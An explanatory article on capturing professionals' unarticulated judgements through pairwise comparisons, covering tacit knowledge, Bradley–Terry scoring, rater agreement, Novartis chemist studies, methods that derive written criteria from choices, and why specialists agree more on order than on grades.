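# Learning from professionals' unarticulated judgements through pairwise comparisons

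## What is an unarticulated judgement, and what does a pairwise comparison record?

Medicinal chemists decide which compounds a drug company should make and test next. Suppose one of them sees two molecules side by side and has to choose which to pursue. She picks one within a few seconds and would probably pick it again next week, but she cannot say what rule she applied. Her choice is an unarticulated judgement, or tacit judgement, which is an evaluation that a professional makes with some consistency but cannot state as a rule. She made it in a pairwise comparison, in which a person sees two items and says which is better, and sometimes by how much.

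The case resembles a real study. In *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023) collected over 5,000 such choices from 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis. They deliberately kept the question vague so that a chemist could discard a molecule on a "gut feeling". Teachers can compare two essays in the same way, and designers two layouts. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave the method a scientific basis in 1927. Attempts to turn professionals' choices into a score that can train or test an AI system are newer. How far that can work depends on what kind of knowledge lies behind a choice and how much of it the choice preserves.

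### Tacit knowledge

In *Tacit Knowing*, Michael Polanyi (1962) gives a classic account of things that people know but cannot tell. He starts with bodily skills. A cyclist knows how to keep her balance even if she has no idea how she does it, or has an "entirely wrong or grossly imperfect idea".

Polanyi distinguishes focal knowing, which is knowing something by attending to it, from subsidiary knowing, which is knowing something by relying on it while attending to something else. A cyclist attends to the ride while relying on many small muscular acts, and a doctor attends to the disease while relying on traces of it in the patient's appearance. People can list what they know in this subsidiary way only vaguely or not at all, because they have not attended to it for its own sake. If they turn their attention to the parts, their performance suffers, and concentrating fully on the parts would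 paralyse it. Asking professionals to spell out every feature while they judge may therefore change their judgement.

On this account, recognition works like skill. People can tell a familiar face from millions of others but cannot say which features they use. The British police of the time had slides of 550 facial characteristics from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but the picture served only as one clue among others. Diagnosticians and insect taxonomists acquire much of their ability through practice under a teacher and could not have learned it from books. Successful teaching does not prove that the teacher has put the knowledge into words. Polanyi argues that the teacher ultimately points at instances and the pupil has to discover what they have in common. A professional making a pairwise comparison does much the same when she points at the better item and leaves someone else,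 or a program, to find the pattern.

This knowledge need not stay hidden. Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify some of the acts that make up a skill. "She cannot say why" therefore describes several situations that call for different remedies.

The professional may have no words for the criterion. One reason is that their view of one feature can depend on others. Kutchukian and colleagues (2012), in *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist*, inferred from one chemist's choices that the chemist liked a certain fused ring system, but disliked it when it was attached to a further ring of another type. A rule that covered all such exceptions would be long, and few people have one in mind. People may also be able to name a criterion without being able to explain to a stranger how to apply it. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of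 Preference*, studied which texts people reward in seven fields, from mathematics to humour. Two annotators read texts that a model trained on those rewards had scored high but that scored low on written criteria. They could spot and name properties such as novelty or a twist, but often could not describe them much further.

A professional may also explain a judgement incorrectly. Polanyi cites an experiment in which people saw nonsense syllables, some of which were followed by an electric shock. They came to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, but named the wrong ones when questioned. A wrong explanation is more troublesome than silence because it can be mistaken for a correct one, and only checking the stated rule against the actual choices will expose the error.

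Finally, the professional might be able to state the criterion if somebody asked well. In the shock experiments, people could readily observe the cues once someone had identified them, and some subjects avoided the shocks consciously. In such cases, a better interview may be enough, and would take much less work than collecting thousands of comparisons.

A bare choice looks the same in all of these situations, so comparisons alone cannot show that the knowledge behind them is tacit. Spangher and colleagues separate what a program can check, what words can state, and what only a model trained on the judgements captures. They tested many rival explanations for the last part, but they call it a "gap" and do not claim to have measured tacit knowledge.

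### Why expert systems were hard to build

Computer scientists ran into the problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when they built expert systems. These programs reason from a specialist's rules, typically of the form "if these findings, then this diagnosis", so their builders had to get the rules from the specialist. Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than a decade of such work at Stanford. He reported that an expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing", and that much of this knowledge stays private because the expert is unable, rather than unwilling, to say how he performs.

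Feigenbaum also thought that patient work on many specific cases could uncover this private knowledge. His example is PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disorders from breathing tests. The engineers worked through 100 chosen cases with a lung physiologist and extracted 55 rules, which no medical textbook of the time recorded. They added rules as they emerged, ran more cases, and showed him the rules' gaps and inconsistencies and the wrong diagnoses they led to, which sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated him. On 150 further cases, the program's diagnoses matched an expert's roughly 90 to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how close a match had to be. The whole process took less than 50 hours of the physiologist's time.

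Other projects had a harder time, partly because of how the builders worked. They asked experts for rules because their programs ran on rules, whether or not the expertise took that form. According to *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of the methods in use, builders also often gave too much weight to textbooks and to experts' claims about how they solve problems. In *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, D'Agapeyeff, who wrote from a company that built such systems, disagreed with the general pessimism. He suggested that extracting expertise can be relatively simple, rather difficult or virtually impossible, depending on the expert and the expertise. PUFF was probably one of the easier cases, because its inputs were measured quantities that already had names, whereas an essay or a page layout doesn't come with a list of named quantities.

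Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues (1986), in *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15*, called the construction of the knowledge base the "major bottleneck" in developing any AI system. They proposed that a program collect examples from experts and work out the rules itself, because experts are better at supplying good examples and counterexamples than at formalising what they know. Pairwise comparison requires even less of experts, who only have to put two things in order and need not supply a correct answer or any answer that stands on its own.

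### What one comparison records

*Bayesian Optimization Augmented with Actively Elicited Expert Knowledge* (2022) puts this in symbols. Let *g* be the expert's own valuation, so that *g*(*x*) is how good item *x* is in her eyes. She cannot report *g*(*x*) as a number. Given two items *x* and *x′*, though, she can return a label:

- 1 if *g*(*x*) ≥ *g*(*x′*)
- 0 if *g*(*x*) < *g*(*x′*)

A materials scientist, for instance, may find it extremely difficult to compute a molecule's potential energy but easier to say which of two molecules is more stable. The paper treats *g* as a biased version of the true quantity. The label preserves only the order as the expert sees it, and she may be mistaken.

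The label doesn't record how strongly the chemist prefers one molecule to another. If three molecules are worth 9, 8 and 2 to her, her choice of the first over the second and her choice of the first over the third are both recorded as a 1. Asking her how strong each preference is recovers some of the missing information.

A pairwise comparison also doesn't record whether either option meets a standard. In an early round of the Novartis study, chemists complained about pairs in which both molecules had clearly problematic parts, which Choung and colleagues call "plague vs. cholera" pairs. A reluctant choice between two bad molecules leaves the same record as a choice between two promising ones, so a project team can't tell from the record whether the winner is worth making.

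The comparison doesn't record the chemist's reason either. She may have thought one molecule hard to synthesise, disliked a ring, or remembered a project that failed, and she may have a different reason for her choice on the next pair. The record also omits her circumstances. In a real project she would usually have test data on both molecules, which the study left out. Nor can we tell from a single choice whether she would repeat it or whether it is consistent with her others, since people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

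Spangher and colleagues have a more basic objection to asking people for comparisons. They consider elicited comparisons an artificial picture of how people in a field make judgements. Citing older psychological work, they add that people under observation tend to fall back on the preferences they can articulate. If so, the method would miss some of the unarticulated judgements it is meant to record. They propose using found judgements instead, such as which papers a conference accepted or which answers readers voted up. Irrelevant factors can affect these too, such as the hour at which somebody posted a joke, and the researchers had to search for such effects and remove them. They did not test elicited judgements against found ones, so their objection is plausible but untested. A quick, loosely worded question like the one at Novartis at least gives the chemist little time to construct a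 justification.

### From choices to a score

The raw material is a list of pairs, each with its winner. The next step assigns every item a latent score, a number inferred so that differences between numbers predict which item is chosen. The standard formula for this is the Bradley–Terry model. If items *i* and *j* have scores *s<sub>i</sub>* and *s<sub>j</sub>*, then

P(*i* chosen over *j*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*s<sub>i</sub>* − *s<sub>j</sub>*)</sup>)

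Equal scores give each item a 50% chance of winning, a difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring item about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives it about 88%. No single comparison records the distance between two items, but it can be estimated from many comparisons. An item that beats its rival slightly more than half the time ends up with a score close to its rival's, while one that almost always wins ends up far above. The missing standard still can't be recovered, because adding 10 to every score leaves every difference unchanged, which makes the zero point arbitrary.

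Researchers usually train a model to compute a score from the item itself, so that it can also rate a molecule or a text that no professional has seen. A reward model does this for new outputs after being trained on human choices, and developers often use its scores to train another model. Developers can also reward outputs that pass a program's checks or satisfy a rubric, which is a written list of scoring criteria. The case for learning from choices is strongest where neither checks nor rubrics capture what professionals value.

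Pairwise choices can also be used for evaluation. For *Chemist-aligned retrosynthesis by ensembling diverse inductive bias models* (2024), nine PhD-level organic chemists compared proposed reactions for making a target molecule. The proposals came from three computer models and from recorded reactions, and the Bradley–Terry model turned the chemists' choices into a score for each source. The researchers also mixed in mostly nonsensical proposals to check that the chemists were paying attention. Evaluation takes less work when it reuses existing choices, as in *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities*, which takes 1,000 of the Novartis choices and tests whether language models prefer the same molecules as the chemists did.

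### Agreement and validity

All of this presupposes that the choices contain something stable to learn. Inter-rater agreement is how often different professionals make the same choice on the same pair. Self-agreement is how often one professional repeats the same choice when the pair comes round again. Raw percentages flatter both, because two people who toss coins will agree on half of all pairs. Kappa corrects for this:

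κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters judge 100 pairs and each picks the left item half the time, they would be expected to agree on 50% of the pairs by chance. If they agree on 70%, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The correction depends on how often the raters pick each side. If both picked the left item 80% of the time, chance agreement would be 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the same 70% would give a kappa of only about 0.06. Shuffling which item appears on which side keeps chance agreement near 50%, unless the raters favour one side of the screen.

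The invented figure is realistic. In their two preliminary rounds, Choung and colleagues measured kappas of 0.40 and 0.32 between chemists, and 0.60 and 0.59 for chemists against their own earlier choices. Self-agreement also limits how well any model can predict a person's choices. If a professional repeats 80% of her choices, finds all pairs equally hard and answers afresh each time, she picks her usual favourite about 89% of the time, and no model can predict her individual choices more often than that.

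Validity is how well a judgement matches the later outcome or true state it is meant to anticipate. Agreement does not guarantee validity, since a whole profession can share a mistake. Michalski and colleagues describe five specialists at a cancer institute in Ljubljana who judged whether breast cancer would recur in patients whose condition five years after the operation was known. The specialists were right in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for random choice between the two outcomes. The AQ15 program, which learned from the outcomes, was right in 60 to 68%, depending on how far the researchers had simplified its rules. A program trained on the specialists' prognoses would have had their errors in its training data as well as their correct judgements. No outcome exists yet for the chemist's two molecules, so somebody would have to make and test both to find out whether she chose well.

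## Can professionals put their criteria into words?

*Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* found no detectable relation between the criteria that chemists at Novartis named and the criteria that predicted their choices. This suggests that a drug company could not capture its chemists' judgement by asking them what they look for and scoring every molecule against their answers. The study was done about a decade before Choung and colleagues collected their pairs at the same company.

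### What nineteen chemists said and what they chose

The nineteen chemists worked at three Novartis sites and all had doctorate-level training. Over two months they looked through about 4,000 fragments, small molecules that a project team can build up into a drug, in batches of 500. Each chemist marked the fragments they would be willing to follow up, rather than comparing pairs. They worked from the structures, without biological test results, and their instructions were deliberately vague. Afterwards they filled in a questionnaire about how they had chosen.

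To find out what the choices depended on, the researchers fitted classifiers to each chemist's selections. A classifier learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones, in this case into fragments the chemist would pick or leave. The researchers described each fragment with 72 computed measures, grouped under 14 headings such as size, polarity, functional groups (clusters of atoms that react in a typical way) and ring topology (how many rings there are and how they join). One type of classifier, a semi-naive Bayesian model, gives each feature points for or against a fragment and adds them up. It can also treat a combination of features as a single feature. The researchers started with the heading that best predicted a chemist's choices and added others only while each improved the predictions by more than a small fixed margin. As an independent check, they trained random forests, which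 use the majority prediction of 500 decision trees.

The chemists named 8.1 criteria on average, while the Bayesian models needed 2.1 and the random forests 1.6. Every chemist named properties that were never useful in either type of classifier. For each heading, the researchers also tested whether the chemists who named it were the ones whose choices depended on it. They found no sign of this (the p-values ran from 0.22 to 0.80, where a small value would have indicated a link). On the same test, the two types of classifier agreed fairly well, with p-values between 0.006 and 0.11, so nineteen people were enough to reveal a strong link. The test could still have missed a weak link between what the chemists said and how they chose.

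One chemist chose fragments mainly by size, preferring larger ones. Both classifiers ranked size first for this chemist, who listed several other properties as important but not size. By default, the software displayed each fragment's number of heavy atoms (those other than hydrogen) with its structure, so size was easy to see.

Some of what the chemists reported was accurate. One had written a list of features before starting, mostly about rings, and used it as a reminder throughout. The chemist's choices reflected those features, but not several others the chemist reported. The chemists also described their general strategy well. Those who said they selected only the best fragments accepted 13% on average, and those who said they excluded only the worst accepted 61%.

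Even a correctly named criterion can be too vague to use as a rule. Two chemists could both write "functional groups" or "rings" on a questionnaire and have quite different judgements in mind. Ring topology was the most common main criterion, shared by eight chemists, but they liked different rings. One favoured fragments with one or two separate rings and disliked certain systems of three fused rings, while a colleague had the opposite preferences. Another chemist usually disliked aromatic heteroatoms (atoms other than carbon in an aromatic ring) but accepted them when the fragment also had a carboxylic acid, perhaps because the acid is a convenient place to attach something.

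The chemists did choose differently. The researchers measured how similar two sets of choices were on a scale from 0 (entirely dissimilar) to 1 (identical), which is not the same as kappa. Chemists' repeated choices on 227 molecules that appeared in more than one batch had an average similarity of 0.52. Different chemists' choices, over all the molecules, had an average similarity of 0.28. At least three quarters of the chemists agreed on only 8% of the fragments, rejecting 7% and accepting 1%. General strictness does not explain this imbalance, since the average chemist accepted 45% of what she saw. A rubric limited to what these chemists agreed on would consist mostly of things to avoid.

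### Did the classifiers find the chemists' own criteria?

A classifier can reproduce a chemist's choices without using the chemist's reasons, so a mismatch between its criteria and the stated ones does not show that chemists do not know why they choose. Molecular properties are often correlated. A chemist who wants plenty of places to attach new groups, for example, may end up choosing larger fragments, and the classifier would then use size to predict the choices. If that happened with the chemist who left size out, the omission was not a mistake.

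The researchers tested their method on simulated chemists, programs that selected fragments by one to four known criteria and made errors 5% of the time. The Bayesian models recovered the right criteria. The random forests did too, but sometimes added wrong ones. When a simulated chemist chose by polar surface area, the random forest also included functional groups, because fragments with more sulfonamide groups tend to have a larger polar surface area. The researchers also simulated chemists who chose at random. No model of their choices had an ROC score above 0.55. This score is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly drawn accepted fragment above a randomly drawn rejected one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The models of the real chemists all scored higher than 0.55, so the real chemists' choices were at least partly systematic.

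These checks make it unlikely that the criteria are artefacts of the method. They are weaker evidence for how many criteria there are. Most real chemists were less consistent than a simulated one that errs 5% of the time, and when choices are noisy, a minor criterion may improve the predictions too little to pass the margin. The estimate of about two therefore includes only criteria strong enough to detect.

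Another difficulty is that the researchers filtered the fragments before the chemists saw them. They removed fragments with unsuitable physical properties or undesirable parts, such as epoxides (reactive three-membered rings), and used models trained on earlier chemists' judgements to select attractive ones. A chemist who would never accept an epoxide had none to reject, so her choices would not reflect this criterion even if she truthfully named it. This may well be true of some of the eight criteria.

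The difference between eight and two is thus weaker evidence of poor self-knowledge than it seems, but the lack of any link between stated and inferred criteria is stronger evidence. The researchers suspect that the chemists rationalised afterwards and reported how many things an expert *should* consider. A better test of the chemist who seemed to choose by size would have used fragments that differed in size but as little as possible in other ways.

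### Experiments on giving reasons

Psychologists have studied wrong explanations under simpler conditions. The classic paper is *Telling More Than We Can Know* by Nisbett and Wilson (1977). In one study, shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, yet 40% chose the one on the far right and 12% the one on the far left. No shopper gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when the experimenters asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little direct access to the processes behind their judgements and instead offer whatever cause seems plausible to them. These explanations can still be right when the real cause is also plausible.

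Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* that the reliability of people's reports depends largely on when and how they are asked. People can report fairly well what they are attending to while they work, but asking them why afterwards invites them to fill gaps. The Novartis questionnaire came after the selections, so it collected the less reliable kind of report. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, doubted that the shoppers were wrong about their reasons. A shopper who moves from left to right and switches whenever the next pair seems at least as good will often end up on the right, but she has still judged by quality, as she says. Similarly, a chemist's choices could correlate with size even though she judged by the criteria she reported.

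Later work has reproduced the finding and found a partial remedy. Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two photographs of faces, secretly handed them the one they had rejected, and asked them to explain the choice. Most people did not notice and explained a choice they had never made. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, repeated the procedure but first guided some participants through a careful description of how they had chosen. With this help, participants noticed the swap about 80% of the time, compared with about 20% in the earlier work. Feigenbaum's patient interviews with the lung physiologist may have succeeded partly for the same reason.

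Giving reasons may also change the judgement itself. In *Thinking Too Much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked. Students who only rated the jams came fairly close to the tasters (a correlation of 0.55), while those who first wrote down their reasons hardly agreed with them (0.11). Wilson and Schooler suggest that people think of the reasons that are easiest to express and then adjust their judgement to fit.

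The evidence since then is mixed. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?*, found that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like advertisements but better at a more analytic task. Wilson, Kraft and Dunn had reported in 1989 that explaining an attitude disrupts it mainly in people who know little about the subject, which suggests that it may disrupt professionals' judgements less. *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* also cites research for a stronger claim, that the unconscious mind can outperform the conscious one on complex decisions, but Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) found no reliable advantage of this kind in a large replication and meta-analysis.

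Researchers who collect written reasons along with choices, as in some studies of designers, can guard against the jam effect with little extra work. They can record each choice before asking for the reason, and omit the question for a random subset of pairs to see whether the choices differ.

### Deriving written criteria from choices

Another approach is to collect only the choices and infer written criteria from them. Most methods for this come from research on chatbots, where the judges, usually crowd workers or ordinary users, compare two answers to the same prompt.

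Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, treat the task as a form of compression. A "constitution" in this field is a list of written principles by which a language model judges answers. The method runs the usual process backwards and looks for the short list of principles with which a language model best reproduces choices that people have already made. It has five steps:

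1. A language model reads one pair at a time, together with the person's choice, and proposes principles that would explain it, such as preferring the more polite answer.
2. A program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. The language model applies each remaining principle to every pair and votes for one answer or marks the principle as irrelevant.
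5. The program drops principles that do not help to reproduce the choices and those that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few.

A principle that matches the choice in 30 pairs and contradicts it in 12 thus scores 18. The 10% threshold filters out rules that fit only a few odd cases, but it would also remove a rare exception that an experienced professional has good reason to make. Findeis and colleagues call the result "lossy" and non-unique because it loses some of the information in the choices, and different lists can reproduce them about equally well. A list that reproduces the choices well is therefore one possible wording of the criteria, and the people who made the choices may never have had it in mind.

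*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) creates a separate rubric for each pair of answers. A language model first decides which aspects of quality matter for the prompt, such as logical consistency or safety. It assesses each answer on these aspects and must quote the passages that support its assessment. A second step compares the two assessments and turns the differences into a few rules. The model then judges the pair by these rules alone, and the researchers discard the rubric if the verdict differs from the human choice. About 3,000 examples were enough to train a smaller model to write such rubrics.

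In one case, the task is to write an executive summary of a company. One answer is a short paragraph, and the other is a long list with headings that breaks off mid-sentence. Without a rubric, the judging model picks the longer answer and cites its detail as a strength. The generated rubric requires a complete summary with no unrequested headings. With this rubric, the model picks the short paragraph, which matches the human label.

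Liu and colleagues describe the differences they extract as causal, but their filter tests only whether a rule leads to the right verdict. A plausible rationalisation would also pass that test. For example, Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers could have produced rules about knit and sheerness that passed it.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, bring in the human choices only at the end. They begin by converting each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that re-expresses such lists through a few active features at a time, then learns 32 recurring kinds of difference, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis".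 A second model checks the description on 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the model's labels correlate with the feature. The last step relates the features to the choices:

P(first answer chosen) = σ(α + β*z* + γℓ)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model, *z* is the strength of the feature, ℓ is the difference in length between the two answers, and α is a constant. The coefficient β measures how much the feature matters after accounting for length. With a β of 0.2, for example, a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature raises an answer's odds of being chosen by about 22%. On LMArena, a website where users vote between chatbot answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 percentage points.

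Because the method identifies features before it considers people's choices, it separates what a set of pairs could reveal from what the choices did reveal. If both answers in every pair are equally formal, no number of choices will show whether people value formality. The missing epoxides at Novartis are the same problem. Anyone who collects comparisons from professionals can look for it before paying for judgements by checking, for each criterion the professionals mention, whether the two items in any pair differ on it.

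All these methods work on text. For molecules, Nahal, Heinonen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Models of Chemist Preferences for Human-in-the-Loop Assisted Drug Discovery*, start from properties that already have names. Three experts rated 150 computer-generated molecules meant to bind to a dopamine receptor called DRD2. They gave scores from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted anything above 50 as a like and the rest as dislikes. The model then explains each expert's likes by ten properties, including molecular weight, lipophilicity (how readily the molecule dissolves in fat), ease of synthesis, suspicious substructures and predicted activity at the receptor:

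P(like) = σ(*w*<sub>1</sub>*g*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*g*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>10</sub>*g*<sub>10</sub>)

Each *g* is the value of a property and each *w* is the weight the expert gives it. The model initially assumes that most weights are close to zero, so a property gets a substantial weight only if the data support it. The model also gives a range of likely values for every weight, which shows how uncertain the explanation is.

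Predicted activity counted for all three experts, who could see it on the screen next to each molecule. Among the other properties, suspicious substructures mattered most to the first expert, lipophilicity to the second and ease of synthesis to the third. A weighted sum of this kind can't represent the conditional preferences that appeared in the Novartis models, such as accepting an atom only when an acid is present, unless somebody adds the combination as a separate property.

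### How much accuracy the wording keeps

The researchers' readable models, which used named properties, predicted the Novartis chemists' choices about as well as benchmark models that used detailed chemical fingerprints and were hard to interpret, and in many cases better. The chemists' own descriptions of their criteria were a poor guide to their choices, even though properties the researchers chose could predict them.

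On text, Movva and colleagues' features predicted choices clearly less well than a reward model trained directly on those choices. Averaged over seven public datasets, the features reached an AUC of 0.672 (the same measure as the ROC score), against 0.766 for the reward model. They kept, on average, 67% of the reward model's advantage over guessing. These results are for the numerical features, which short descriptions capture only in part, so somebody who had only the descriptions would probably predict less well. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* applies the same approach to six datasets and reports that five to ten worded concepts account for much of what can be predicted.

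Findeis and colleagues did test the words alone. On ordinary human choices about chatbot answers, a language model agreed with people about as often with their constitution as without it. The model already shared most of the human preferences, so this could not show whether it used the principles. They therefore reversed all the choices, so that the worse answer counted as the better one. GPT-4o then agreed with 27% of the choices without a constitution and 66% with one derived from only 65 pairs. In a larger run the figures were 34% and 61%. The older GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same text. How much a written criterion conveys depends on who reads it, and this presumably applies to junior chemists as much as to language models.

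Rubrics raised accuracy considerably in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. On three public benchmarks, a judging model without rubrics picked the preferred answer 76.4% of the time on average. Accuracy rose to 79.0% with rubrics from a model trained to write them in one step, without first comparing strengths and weaknesses, and to 85.8% with the full method. The best conventional reward model in their comparison reached 81.4%.

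Liu and colleagues' work does not show that words can replace learned scores for professional work. In the cases they print, the worse answer has a fault that anyone can point to, such as a truncated sentence or a misspelt function name. The model also writes each rubric after seeing both answers, so it can tailor the rubric to that pair. Professionals would have to write criteria that work on pairs they have not seen.

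Putting criteria into words can even improve prediction when there are few choices to learn from. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model name ten dimensions on which films differ, such as emotional depth, and ten for moral dilemmas. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 20 choices from each participant. Compared with using ten arbitrary dimensions, restricting the model to the ten named ones raised its accuracy on choices not used to fit it by 6.8 percentage points for films and 8.1 for dilemmas. Two films differ in thousands of ways, and using the named dimensions focuses the model on differences that people might plausibly care about. This is useful in practice because few professionals will sit through thousands of comparisons.

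Putting criteria into words therefore loses between none and about a third of the predictable part of the judgements, though most of these figures come from lay people judging chatbot answers. The gap that Spangher and colleagues report between what can be put into words and what a trained model captures also varies by field. It may be small where chemists' choices depend on properties that chemistry has already named.

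### Whether people recognise the wording as theirs

The Novartis researchers did not show the chemists the results, so the chemist who chose by size could not confirm or dispute that finding. Nahal and colleagues did compare their model with the experts' own accounts, and they reported a good match. For example, the third expert had mentioned ease of synthesis, and the model gave that property a high weight.

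The match is weak evidence, because all three experts are co-authors of the paper and the researchers used the experts' accounts to decide which model was right. A random forest trained on the same ratings also identified molecular weight as important, which no expert had emphasised, and the researchers counted this against the forest. In the Novartis study, the same disagreement would have counted against the chemist. Neither study had independent evidence of what the experts relied on. Nahal and colleagues also did not set aside any ratings to test their models, so a close match does not show which explanation predicts better.

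Some of the matches are also loose. The first expert rejected molecules that looked "odd" compared with known binders, and the researchers interpreted the weight on suspicious substructures as reflecting this. But a molecule can look unfamiliar without containing a suspicious substructure.

Movva and colleagues had a larger and more independent source, a dataset in which annotators had explained some of their choices in writing. Their method did not use these explanations. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the four features active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for four features picked at random from the inactive ones. The method thus finds a good part of what people say about their choices, though loose matching evidently accounts for some of the agreement. Nobody asked the annotators whether they recognised the feature descriptions. Three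 outside machine-learning researchers rated 41 of 47 features as helpful, which suggests the descriptions are useful to developers.

Wojtowicz and colleagues asked members of the public to check a model's descriptions of their own preferences. After each choice, some participants saw statements of what the model had inferred from it and could confirm or remove them. At the end, they compared two summaries of their preferences, one from a model that used this feedback and one from a model that did not. For films, they clearly preferred the summary based on their feedback, by 1.07 points on a six-point scale. But the feedback did not improve the model's predictions of their choices (accuracy changed by −0.7 percentage points, well within chance). The comparison is slightly uneven, because the researchers tuned the models for the accuracy test after participants had seen summaries from an earlier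 setting. Even so, when a professional agrees with a description of her criteria, this shows mainly that the description sounds right to her.

Her corrections are more informative because they can be tested against new choices. When participants in the same experiments could change how strongly a statement applied, their edits improved predictions by 2.6 percentage points for films and 2.3 for dilemmas. When they could only confirm or remove statements, predictions for dilemmas improved by 4.5 points. The same procedure would suit chemists or teachers, who could edit their inferred criteria so that researchers could check whether the edited version predicts their next hundred choices better than the original. None of these studies has tried this with professionals.

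## Why ask which of two is better instead of asking for a score?

The main argument for comparisons is that people who see the same differences may use a scale differently. Two doctors can agree about which of any two patients is sicker and still disagree about who is ill, because they set different thresholds for illness. People who cannot state their criteria can still give scores, as the three experts did when they rated molecules from 0 to 100. Scores can seem more useful than choices because they take one judgement per item and appear to show how good each item is.

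### Five cases and two cut-offs

Suppose Dr Ito and Dr Lund look at five photographs of eyes, and for each photograph they both perceive the same severity. Dr Ito calls an eye diseased when the severity is above 40, and Dr Lund calls it diseased when the severity is above 80.

| Photograph | Severity both perceive | Dr Ito (line at 40) | Dr Lund (line at 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | healthy | healthy |
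| B | 30 | healthy | healthy |
| C | 50 | diseased | healthy |
| D | 70 | diseased | healthy |
| E | 90 | diseased | diseased |

They would agree every time if they compared all ten possible pairs of photographs and said which eye was worse. But they give the same grade to only three of the five photographs. Chance would produce 44% agreement, so kappa is about 0.29, and someone who had only their grades might conclude that they hardly agree on what the disease looks like.

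Grades also lose information about order. Dr Lund gives A, B, C and D the same grade, so his grades leave six of the ten pairs tied, and Dr Ito's leave four. A finer scale would separate more cases but also give the doctors more boundaries between grades to disagree about.

Comparisons don't show which doctor is right about C and D. If a diagnosis leads to treatment, the two doctors will treat different patients even if they agree on the order. Comparisons also help only if the doctors do agree on the order. If Dr Lund thought C worse than D, the two would disagree on that pair as well. Only testing professionals can show how much they disagree about order and how much about cut-offs.

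### Anchoring and drift

One person's cut-off can also move. Anchoring is the effect of a reference value, often something the person has just seen, on their judgement. After twenty severe cases, Dr Ito may find a moderate one mild, as if she had moved her line from 40 to 60. She would then call photograph C healthy in the afternoon after calling it diseased in the morning. Drift is a gradual change of this kind over a long session, as when an examiner becomes stricter while marking a pile of essays. The psychologist Donald Laming denied that absolute judgement exists. If he is right, someone who scores a single item is still comparing it with something, and presenting a pair at least determines what they compare it with.

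A shift that affects both items equally cancels out. If everything looks 15 points milder to Dr Ito by the afternoon, C falls to 35 and D to 55, and D is still worse. But comparisons don't protect against a change in the criterion itself. A chemist who has just seen a series of greasy molecules may give more weight to solubility for the next hour and reverse some of her earlier choices. She may also get tired and careless. Researchers can check for both problems by showing some pairs at both the start and end of a session. They can also give each judge the pairs in a different random order so that late-session errors don't all fall on the same items.

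### Plus disease in premature babies

Retinopathy of prematurity is a disease of the blood vessels in the retina that can blind premature babies. An important sign that a baby needs treatment is plus disease, in which the vessels at the back of the eye are abnormally wide and twisted. Doctors call milder changes pre-plus. Since width and twisting are matters of degree, a doctor has to decide where pre-plus begins and where plus disease begins.

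Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues (2016), in *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, asked eight specialists, each with more than ten years' experience, to classify photographs as normal, pre-plus or plus. Each photograph had a reference diagnosis based on three graders and the clinical examination. The specialists matched it for 80 to 94% of photographs in a set of 100, but for only 29 to 79% in a set of 34. The average weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises confusing normal with plus more than confusing neighbouring grades, was 0.30.

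The researchers then ordered the photographs by average grade. Each specialist had a consistent bias, as if switching from normal to pre-plus and from pre-plus to plus at personal cut-offs. A statistical model based on the photograph and the specialist explained about 82% of the variation in grades in the larger set and 66% in the smaller one. These results are consistent with the specialists differing mainly in strictness, although the unexplained variation could include disagreements about order. The order also came from the specialists' own grades, so the analysis could not show whether each specialist would have ordered the photographs the same way.

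In a companion paper with the same main title, Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues (2016) addressed this by asking six specialists both to classify photographs and to compare them in pairs. The researchers turned the comparisons into rankings with the Elo method, which chess organisations use to rate players from their results. On the set of 34 photographs, weighted kappa for the classifications averaged 0.27 and ranged from 0.06 to 0.63. The specialists' rankings had an average correlation of 0.84, and the lowest was 0.74.

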